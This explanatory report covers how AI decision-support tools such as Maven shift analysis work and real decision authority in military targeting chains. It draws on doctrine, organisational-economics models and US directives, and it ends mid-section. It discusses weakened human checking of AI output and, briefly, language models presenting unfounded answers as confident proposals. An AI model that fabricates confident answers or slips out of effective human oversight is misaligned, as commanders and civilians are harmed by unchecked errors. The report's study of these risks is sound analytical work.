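# How AI tools change who analyses military data and who holds decision authority in command chains

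## How military data is analysed and decisions are authorised

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems, a type of software, to gather and interpret data and to suggest actions, which a person can accept or reject. Current uses include searching satellite and drone imagery, summarising reports, planning supplies and proposing targets. Much of this work once needed large teams of trained analysts, so the software changes how a headquarters divides its work, and it may change which level of command makes decisions. Targeting, which means choosing what to act against and how, gives the clearest view of how work and decisions were divided before AI, because the United States and NATO publish detailed doctrine on it.

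### Commanders, staffs and delegated authority

A chain of command is the line of authority that carries orders from a country's political leaders down to its smallest military units. In the United States, it runs from the president and the secretary of defense to a combatant commander, who is responsible for a region or a worldwide function. Below that officer, a joint force commander leads the land, sea and air forces in an operation. Each of those forces has its own component commander, and unit commanders answer to that officer.

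Every senior commander has a staff. The US Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* defines command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. Staff officers gather information, draft plans and advise, but have no such authority of their own. American joint headquarters number their staff sections: J-2 is intelligence, J-3 operations, J-4 logistics and J-5 future plans. A military lawyer advises them all. The same division between advising and deciding applies to legal matters. Lawyers help to write the rules of engagement, the directives on when forces may fight, but operations and planning officers lead that work, according to *Authorities* (2016), a paper from Joint Staff J7, the Pentagon's joint training directorate. Commanders and operators then decide, within those rules, whether to use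 force.

A decision right is the recognised power of a post or person to make a particular kind of decision. Commanders delegate some, but not all, of these rights through plans and orders. Joint Staff J7 explains that a combatant commander cannot give away the full authority of the post but can delegate operational control, which is the power to organise forces, assign tasks and set objectives. The key right for attacks is target engagement authority, which NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines as the authority granted to a commander to approve the engagement of a target. Where the rules permit, that commander may pass it further down after weighing the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the likely collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. This authority usually comes with conditions. For example, an officer might be allowed to approve a strike on a lorry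 in open desert but have to ask a superior about the same lorry in a market street.

Superiors withdraw a right in the same way, by issuing a new order or by reserving certain cases for themselves. The United States has moved approval of air strikes both up and down the chain of command. CBS News reported from a leaked study that commanders needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, for strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The Biden administration later applied similar policies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* records that the coalition fighting the Islamic State group moved the decision on acceptable civilian risk from the head of US Central Command down to the task force commander or his deputy. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that senior officers could now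 strike targets that already had an official terrorist designation without asking the White House. A defence official said military leaders had found the earlier system too slow. Because governments and generals can move approval of strikes up or down for policy reasons, a shift that follows the arrival of AI software is not by itself evidence that the software caused it.

Western forces generally favour delegation. Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to decide how. This lets lower levels approve actions and speeds decisions, but Joint Staff J7 warns that it also carries risk. Commanders limit that risk through trust, clear guidance and a shared understanding of who may approve what, and some staffs list these approval rights in a table. The US Air Force also delegates because an enemy may cut communications. Its *Air Force Doctrine Publication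 3-60, Targeting* calls for people at every level who can make decisions when they have lost contact with their superiors.

### One target, from image to strike

Suppose a joint force commander wants to stop enemy rocket fire, and a drone films lorries unloading long crates at a warehouse on the edge of a town. The American doctrine for joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out six phases for handling such a case: objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The Joint Chiefs replaced that edition in September 2024, but the same phases still appear in the US Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026).

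The intelligence section, which sets the priorities for collection, had sent the drone there. An imagery analyst watches the film, counts the lorries, estimates the size of the crates and writes a report. A targeteer, a specialist trained to develop and assess targets, then opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about the warehouse. The folder has to include the building's location and its use to the enemy, because a warehouse matters only if rocket supply depends on it.

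Film of crates does not show what is in them, so an all-source analyst compares it with intercepted communications, informants' reports and published material. If the building might also store food for the town, the commander can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that the staff have understood its function correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies would have less capacity for the doubtful ones. The commander may still attack even if the agencies doubt the staff's assessment.

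The staff also check the site against the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. In this example, a clinic next door is on the list. The warehouse then goes to a validation board, which assesses whether an attack would comply with the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. In NATO operations the commander chairs this board or delegates the chair, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The lawyer's advice depends on two principles. Distinction permits attacks only on military objectives, and proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The board might validate the warehouse but allow aircraft to strike only at night, when the clinic is empty.

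Other specialists then work out how to hit the building. One matches a weapon to it, another measures the exact coordinates of the aimpoint, and a third estimates the collateral damage. US Air Force analysts who measure coordinates take initial training, learn on the job and then keep up their proficiency, but the first two stages alone do not earn them certification. Those who estimate collateral damage must complete an accredited course and pass an evaluation. Their figures inform the decision, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike on casualty estimates alone. If the expected damage exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

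Otherwise the warehouse goes on a draft list of targets, ranked by priority. Representatives of the staff and the component commands review the list, and the joint force commander, or a delegate, approves, rejects or changes it. The air component assigns aircraft and issues orders. Before the attack, planners and crews confirm that the target still matches the description in its folder. Afterwards, analysts study footage of the strike, assess the damage and how well the weapon performed, and recommend whether to attack again.

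The approving commander has probably not watched the original footage. Targeteers condense each folder into a brief, and planners condense the briefs into a presentation, so the commander judges a summary that rests on many earlier judgements. If software takes over some of those judgements, it can change what reaches the commander even though the same person still gives approval. Organisation theorists call this a gap between formal authority and real authority.

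Most of the work came well before the approval. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes analysts consulting several unconnected systems and carrying printouts between terminals. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told the institute in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, said analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data. He was recalling the problem his own programme set out to solve, so the figure is better read as an impression than as a measurement, but it suggests that software could save the most work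 in assembling data.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target because the staff had time to study it, list it and put it in a plan. If a rocket launcher drives out of it, the launcher is a dynamic target, which the staff find during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and too late to include in the plan. American forces handle dynamic targets in six steps. They find a possible target, fix its identity and position, track it, "target" it (validate it, check restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage it, and assess the result. The same general standards of intelligence apply, though the staff may know the target in less detail when they attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete all the steps itself, with a much shorter approval process.

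Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the time available, which governs how many people can check the evidence. The US Air Force cautions against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule an attack on a vehicle whose movements they know, while a bunker discovered that morning may need dynamic targeting.

For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crews. That advice is easy to apply when one post clearly has the best information, but harder once software shows every headquarters the same live picture. A general far from the fighting may then seem as well placed to decide as the officer on the spot.

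### What decision-support software does

Early computer systems for supporting military decisions, from the 1970s, relied on decision trees that people wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026), whereas developers now train systems on large amounts of data. A system's output may be a label on an image, a warning, a summary, or a ranked list of courses of action, which are worked-out plans for a commander to choose from.

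Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without a further human decision, whereas a decision-support system produces advice that someone must act on. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately because an objection to one may not apply to the other. A critic of autonomous weapons may ask whether any person chose a particular target. A person does choose when using decision support, but may have exercised little judgement in doing so. For example, the order in which software ranks options can influence which of them a commander seriously considers.

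Current systems rely mainly on two kinds of AI: computer vision and large language models. Computer vision finds and labels objects in images, and developers often train it on specialised image collections. In the warehouse example, it could count the lorries or draw a box around a launcher. A large language model is trained on very large and varied bodies of text to answer questions and draft prose. A targeteer could ask it which reports mention the warehouse, or have it write a first draft of the target brief. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support software, uses both.

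Vision models and language models also tend to fail differently. A vision model may label a water pipe as a rocket, and an analyst looking at the same picture has some chance of noticing. A language model may write a fluent sentence about a delivery that no source reported, and the reader has to check the sources to discover the error.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when software labels a pipe a rocket and the analyst passes the label on. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when software does not flag families sheltering in a warehouse and nobody looks for them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's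 output when following it would have been better.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Missed benefit; a sign of algorithm aversion if it recurs |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission, or of omission if the "advice" was a missing alert; a sign of automation bias if it recurs | Sound correction |

The table sorts single outcomes, but the two biases are tendencies, which one outcome rarely proves. Suppose software labels 100 buildings and gets 90 right, while an analyst working alone would get 80 right. An analyst who accepts every label makes ten mistakes instead of 20, but still relies on the software too much if a quick look at a second source would have caught six of the ten. Calibrated reliance means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants. Judging it requires knowing how often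 the system is right, how well the person does without it, and what checks there was time to make.

Making a system more reliable does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Someone who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to check the next one. Time pressure may add to the bias, since officers who must decide quickly have a motive to leave more of the judgement to the system.

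Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement. The case belongs in the top right cell of the table, though it may not have been aversion in the strict sense, because a frightened crew can misread a display without distrusting the machine.

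### Three questions about AI in the command chain

Software that can search and summarise military data may change who analyses it. Specialists may do the same work faster, people without their training may take it over, or some of the checks may not be done at all.

Formal orders show who may approve a strike, but not whose information shaped the approval or whether a superior with a live picture stepped in. The US Army has no settled answer on who decides. *Mission Command*, a list of research topics from the US Army Transformation and Training Command, includes the questions of how commanders can use AI while still enabling mission command and what risks AI brings to trust between senior and junior commanders.

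The third question is when reliance on the software becomes excessive. To answer it, an investigator would have to establish what the software produced, what the people involved could have checked in the time they had, and whether they checked it. A wrong strike alone is not enough to show excessive reliance, since people also made wrong strikes when they worked from printouts.

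## What theories of organisation predict about where decisions move

Economists who study companies developed the theory of formal and real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In one example, a company's top executives have the right to choose among projects but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

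### A commander with too many cases

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior holds formal authority and a subordinate recommends a project. Both try to find out what the available projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, because a choice of her own could easily be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

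Suppose a targeting officer proposes strikes to a commander and understands nine cases in ten, so e is 0.9. When proposals are few, the commander has time to understand six in ten, so E is 0.6. Out of 100 cases, she decides 60 from her own knowledge, the officer in effect decides 36, and 4 lapse because neither knows enough. If proposals increase until she can understand only one in ten, she decides 10, the officer in effect decides 81, and 9 lapse. Without any change in orders, the officer's share has risen from 0.36 to 0.81.

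How much she loses from this depends on how often the two want the same thing, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. If they prefer the same option in four cases out of five, the number of approvals she would have changed with full knowledge rises from about seven in 100 to about 16.

The example keeps e at 0.9 for simplicity. In the full model, a subordinate makes more effort when he expects his superior to overrule him less, so e would rise as E fell and his share would grow further. Aghion and Tirole count this extra effort as a benefit of overload, since the superior gains initiative from her subordinates even as she loses control. They calculate that an organisation of the best size always overloads her to some degree.

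Urgency also moves control downwards. When a rocket launcher will keep firing until it drives away in T minutes, a commander can approve her officer's plan at once or investigate first while the rockets fall. Let α be the share of the full benefit that she can expect from an unchecked plan, and λ the initial chance per minute that investigating gives her the answer. Aghion and Tirole's equations imply that, if she values every minute equally, she does best to approve without any check when α/(1 − α) is at least λT. If λ is 0.2, this applies to any launcher that will leave within 20 minutes when α is 0.8, and within 45 minutes when α is 0.9. She therefore approves more plans unchecked as her trust in their source grows. The equations treat a poor choice only as a lost benefit, but a strike on the wrong building also does harm, which lowers α and gives her more reason to check.

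### Software in the subordinate's place

Much of this reasoning still applies when software makes the recommendation. A commander who lacks the time or ability to assess a ranked list of targets will tend to take the top one. Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a set of slides on the economics of machine prediction, considers a person who oversees a machine across many kinds of situation. If the person's judgement gets worse as the variety grows, beyond some point real authority lies with the machine.

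When a commander stops checking a human subordinate, she gives up some control, but the subordinate shows more initiative. Software does not change in this way, so a commander who stops checking it gives up the same control and saves only her own time.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who knows nothing says so and recommends nothing. A language model may generate an unfounded answer instead, so some of the nine cases in 100 that lapsed in the example would reach the commander as confidently worded proposals.

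The formula multiplies (1 − E) by e, which makes sense only if the two parties learn about a case independently. In a modern headquarters they may not. If the commander checks a proposed target on a map that the same software has labelled, a wrong label affects both the proposal and her check, so she knows less about the target than she thinks.

A program also has no career to advance and no preferred outcome, so for software, congruence has to mean how well the goals and thresholds that people built into it match what the commander wants in this case. Some of the real authority therefore belongs to whoever chose the training data or set the confidence level required for a building to appear on the list. That person may work for a contractor and may never learn which strikes followed.

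A better machine can also weaken the reason to check it. In Aghion and Tirole's model the superior keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, where B is what her preferred project is worth to her and α is the congruence. A higher e makes that quantity smaller. Take α as 0.8 again and choose a simple cost curve that makes her best level of checking E = 1 − αe. Software then raises e from 0.5 to 0.9:

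| | Before (e = 0.5) | After (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander's best level of checking, E** | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| **Cases in 100 where she gets the option she prefers** | 76 | 80 |
| **Cases where she approves an option she would have changed** | 4 | 13 |
| **Cases where nothing happens** | 20 | 7 |

The commander is better off by her own standards because she gets what she wants more often with less work. Her bad approvals have still more than tripled, but this does not show automation bias, because checking less was a sensible response to a better adviser. The calculation leaves out the harm that bad approvals do to other people. If civilians bear much of that harm, the amount of checking that suits a busy headquarters will be too low.

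*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives a decision either to a person or to an AI whose choices fit the organisation's aims more closely. The person will work out what the options are worth only if they have enough reason to make the effort. An organisation that needs this effort is more likely to leave the person in charge, and may even be better off spending less on making the AI reliable. An armed force that buys more accurate image recognition therefore cannot assume that its people and software together will become more accurate by the same amount.

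### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior and a subordinate have somewhat different goals, but Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why an organisation would have levels even if everyone shared the same goals. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, so workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists. For example, an imagery analyst can count lorries and consult a missile expert only when an unusual crate appears.

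*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses this model to separate two effects of computers. Information technology makes knowledge easier to get, so people lower down can solve more problems themselves. Nurses, for example, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Communication technology makes it easier to ask the level above, so people lower down need to know less and decide less. A century ago an ambassador could decide on war and peace because the capital was too far away to consult, but now the capital makes those decisions.

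A hypothetical example shows how the two effects change a specialist's workload. Suppose that a specialist would need half a day to solve all the problems one junior analyst receives in a day, and the junior refers 20 per cent of them to the specialist. Each junior then uses a tenth of the specialist's day, so one specialist can support ten juniors. If a search tool lets juniors refer only 10 per cent, one specialist can support 20. Suppose instead that a video link halves the time each question takes, and the headquarters responds by training juniors less, so that they refer 40 per cent. The specialist still supports ten juniors but now decides 40 per cent of the cases instead of 20, a change that would not appear in a count of staff.

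Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, combining a 2006 survey of plant managers with records of each firm's technology. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products in firms with planning software that brought company data together, and less in firms with internal data networks. Factory-floor workers had more freedom in firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, but the networks' apparent effect on those workers was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

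"The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization" also looks for evidence of causation. Firms closer to the German headquarters of SAP, the leading seller of planning software, were more likely to use such software, and their plant managers had more autonomy. The effects were small. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of firms with planning software was associated with an increase in managers' autonomy of about 0.04 standard deviations, and a similar rise in networks was associated with a decrease of about the same size. Factories also differ from military commands in that they have no enemy trying to cut their networks.

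One AI system can move decisions either down or up the chain of command because it is both a search tool and a communication network. A company commander can ask it in ordinary language what is behind the next ridge, which once required a request to the intelligence staff. A general can ask it what the company is doing, which once required a radio call and a wait for the reply. The software may be identical at both levels, so its technical description does not show which way decisions will move. That depends more on who has access to which data, whether the communication links hold, and who has time to look at the data.

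Software can also take over the lower level's work entirely. Bloom and colleagues consider this possibility as an alternative to their own account. If a machine does the routine tasks, the worker's share shrinks while the manager's stays the same. Their results do not fit this explanation, because factory workers with better tools had more freedom. It may fit image-labelling software better, because that software does the junior analyst's most common task itself.

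### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, ask which human work becomes more valuable when machines take over other tasks. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape in an image is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Good data and sound judgement become more valuable as machines make prediction easier, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. They then sort military tasks by how much good data and sound judgement are available.

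| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Their argument implies that if people can state a judgement in advance, one decision can govern thousands of cases. A commander might order that the software never propose striking a building within 200 metres of a hospital, and so control all those cases from the top. If the judgement depends on the details, such as whether a rocket store justifies the risk to the clinic next door, someone has to make it each time, and much of that work falls to people lower in the chain of command.

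In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect most military judgement to depend on details, so they expect organisations to become more complicated and need better-educated people. In their account, earlier technology also moved human work elsewhere. For example, guided weapons allowed smaller forces to hit precise targets but required more elaborate command and control. With AI, they expect junior personnel to have to assess the data behind a prediction and sometimes reprogram the system during an operation. They add that good data and clear judgement may be lacking in war, so AI may bring friction and controversy to the forces that adopt it.

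Lindsay's later *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* extends the point to administration. Armed forces that want to automate decisions will need more standard procedures, and may end up with more than they can manage. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence in the 1980s. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only because people kept repairing it in the field, and that the armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to repair it.

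Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that people will become more important in war relies heavily on how difficult judgement is there. The economics gives this argument weaker support in the hardest cases. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Goldfarb, models a choice between a safe action and a risky one. It finds that better prediction makes judgement more valuable only as long as judgement is not too difficult. Someone who cannot work out what an outcome is worth gains little from a better forecast of it.

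AI has also moved beyond prediction in the narrow sense used in 2020. *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) describes a demonstration of software from Palantir, which builds Maven. An analyst asked for options against an enemy unit, and the software offered an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team. Someone still has to decide what a good result would be, but choosing which options to list already involves some of the judgement that the theory assigns to people.

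### Three claims about command

Delaporte argues that such tools strengthen mission command, because units that can query the data and generate their own options will understand their situation sooner and can act faster within the commander's intent. This argument matches Bloom and colleagues' example of the nurse. It is most persuasive for a unit that has lost contact with its superiors, but it depends on the tool still working there. Jamming that prevents a general from intervening may also cut the unit off from the servers that run the software.

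Others expect more interference from above. Mission command arose partly because messages travelled too slowly for distant leaders to direct the fighting. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command". Stephanie Albanese, an Air Force captain, raises a similar concern in a 2025 paper. According to a summary by US Army Transformation and Training Command, AI delivers the same live data to every level of command at once and risks weakening subordinates' initiative.

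Aghion and Tirole's model explains how this could happen. A superior who is already well informed has less to gain from delegating, so she keeps the decision. Her subordinates then have less reason to gather information, since she will probably overrule them. The model also suggests that subordinates whose aims differ from hers may withhold information to avoid interference, which they cannot do with data that reaches her automatically.

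However, a general who can see 40 companies on a screen still cannot study all 40, so E may rise sharply for the few cases the general watches and stay low for the rest. The general would probably interfere closely in conspicuous cases and approve the others quickly. Subordinates who cannot tell which cases the general is watching may grow cautious in all of them.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) offers a way to avoid this. It treats the difference in what each level knows as a pillar of mission command. In its scheme, AI condenses reports on the way up and turns guidance into short instructions on the way down, so nobody receives everything. That would reduce the demands on the general's attention, but it would also let the software and the people who configure it determine what each level sees.

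In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Johnson expects strain at both ends of the command chain. The OODA loop is a military model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Charles Krulak, a US Marine Corps general, coined the term "strategic corporal" in the 1990s for a junior leader whose small actions have large political effects. Johnson discusses this figure alongside the "tactical general", a senior officer who uses modern communications to direct small units. He thinks junior leaders will struggle to judge an algorithm's reliability and ethics during combat. Under pressure, some may defer to the algorithm, while others may change its settings without permission and come into conflict with their superiors.

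Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that advanced AI will produce plans so unfamiliar that commanders will become the agents who carry out its plans, rather than directing it. They point to a move made in 2016 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts took the move for a mistake, but it helped the program win. Hill and Blair doubt that explanations can solve the problem, because a system can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the probability that the commander learns enough to judge the plan, would stay near zero however long the commander studied it.

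In Go the rules are fixed, the score is clear and a program can play millions of practice games. Goldfarb and Lindsay would put Go among tasks with good data and clear judgment, and military strategy among those with poor data and difficult judgment. AlphaGo's success is therefore weak evidence that a war plan that baffles experts is a good one, though it does show that their disbelief is not a strong reason to reject the plan.

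Hill and Blair's remedy comes from artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations agree. Several independently built AI systems would work on the same problem, and a person would step in when their answers differed. If two systems each err independently in 10 per cent of cases, both err in 1 per cent. If they were trained on the same flawed data, both could err in nearly 10 per cent, and their agreement would give the commander false confidence. Agreement also does not show that the systems are pursuing what the commander wants.

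Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that human authority over the machine become more or less direct as speed and the risk of escalation change. A commander might approve each action in a tense stand-off but only supervise the machine once fighting is under way. This would make it harder to establish later who decided, because the answer would differ from hour to hour.

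### What evidence could confirm or contradict the theories

If Aghion and Tirole's reasoning applies to headquarters, approvers who receive more proposals without more help will spend less time on each and overrule fewer. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A low count could also mean the advice was good, or the superior chose to leave minor matters alone. Logs of how long each approval took, and which files the approver opened first, would help separate these explanations.

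The prediction that people check a more accurate machine less closely is easier to test. Experimenters can plant the same errors in the output of a more accurate and a less accurate system, and compare how often people catch them. If people catch them just as often in the more accurate system's output, the prediction is wrong.

Bloom and colleagues' distinction implies that units with good search tools and poor links to headquarters will decide more for themselves, while units that send live data to a headquarters with time to watch will decide less. A comparison of such units would have to allow for cases where governments changed who approves an action for political reasons, as American governments have done with air strikes.

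Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would be weaker if an armed force cut its analysts and planners without replacing them with data engineers, testers or contractors, and still made equally good decisions. Armed forces could test this by trying out proposals for much smaller staffs. The idea that commanders will carry out plans they cannot understand needs more direct evidence, such as cases of officers who approved a plan but could not later explain why it should work.

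Theory cannot predict how large any of these effects will be. The values of E and e in the examples are invented, and real headquarters do not record them. Together, the theories are also flexible enough to explain almost any result. An upward move can be attributed to easier communication, a downward move to easier access to information, and no move to the two effects cancelling out. The theories are therefore useful only if an investigator states beforehand which effect should dominate in which unit. Moving a decision to another level may make it better or worse, depending on what the people there know about the target.

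## What laws, directives and supplier terms say about who may decide

Laws, directives and contracts set out who may make a decision and what that person must do first. They are good evidence of formal authority but not of real authority, because a commander signs the same approval whether they study a target for an hour or glance at it for ten seconds.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on machines and the use of force is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest known version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

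That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once activated. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends this approach with an example from naval aviation. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and taking control would make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible, which shows that responsibility does not always require direct control. The example is a weaker guide to targeting, because catapult launches are much alike and engineers can measure whether they worked, while buildings and their uses vary.

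Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before forces use them. The officials check that operators can understand the controls, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that testing covers realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

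### Software that only advises

The directive applies only to weapons. On a plain reading, that excludes most of what the Maven Smart System does, since it combines reports and proposes targets that people then attack by other means. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking targets already selected. The directive could therefore cover ranking software built into a missile launcher but not the same software on a staff officer's screen.

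The directive may therefore require two rounds of senior approval for a weapon that chooses a single target by itself, but it requires neither for a program that proposes a thousand targets to a busy headquarters. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles are worded to cover all its AI. They direct personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, but do not name an official who must approve advisory software or specify how accurate it must be.

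SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and found that both affect people's role in targeting decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring advisory software under the directive, but the drafters would have to decide whether the directive also covered every map and search tool that targeting staff use.

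The US House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would cover planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". He argued that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how software has reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight, but he expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the tools improve.

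### Orders to move faster

While Congress considered wider controls, the administration pushed for faster adoption of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI on 9 January 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it prioritises faster adoption in pursuit of "Military AI Dominance" and "apparently" removes the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The removal is doubtful, because that requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still described it as established there in the summer. The memorandum seems to have changed the department's priorities without repealing the rule.

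Liang also reports that Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) and also calls for "maintaining rigorous oversight" (Small Wars Journal, 2026). These aims could conflict whenever a supplier replaces its model, because the directive's 2023 version requires tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A force that receives several new models a year must either spend time testing each one or test less.

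Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how Hegseth would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public since. The executive can change the directive without a vote in Congress. One expert told Small Wars Journal that the executive can also reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such rules.

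### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The AI company Anthropic rejected new Pentagon contract terms that would have removed safeguards against using its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

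On 27 February Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon soon signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". By May, Klare reported, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from providing services to the military.

The case for the Pentagon's terms is that officials who answer to voters and courts should make decisions about force. Letting a company forbid a lawful operation gives it a kind of veto, although nobody elected it and it may know little about the operation. Commanders would also find it hard to plan if each supplier set different conditions, especially if a dispute over what those conditions meant arose during a war.

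A supplier, however, may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a use can be lawful in principle before the model is reliable enough for it. Existing limits on autonomous weapons are also fragile, because the Pentagon can waive its own review. Companies in other industries also decline contracts, and their customers can go elsewhere. The Pentagon did, but it also penalised the company, in what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The argument that a supplier should not control military decisions is a stronger reason to change supplier than to penalise one.

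The Pentagon quickly found a replacement, which suggests that one company's refusal gives little lasting protection. The disputed safeguards, bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, also had little to do with decision support. Claude was already helping to rank targets for people to approve, and neither ban would have stopped that. Even if Anthropic had won every point, an officer could still have approved the top name on a list without reading further.

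### What the law requires of the person who approves

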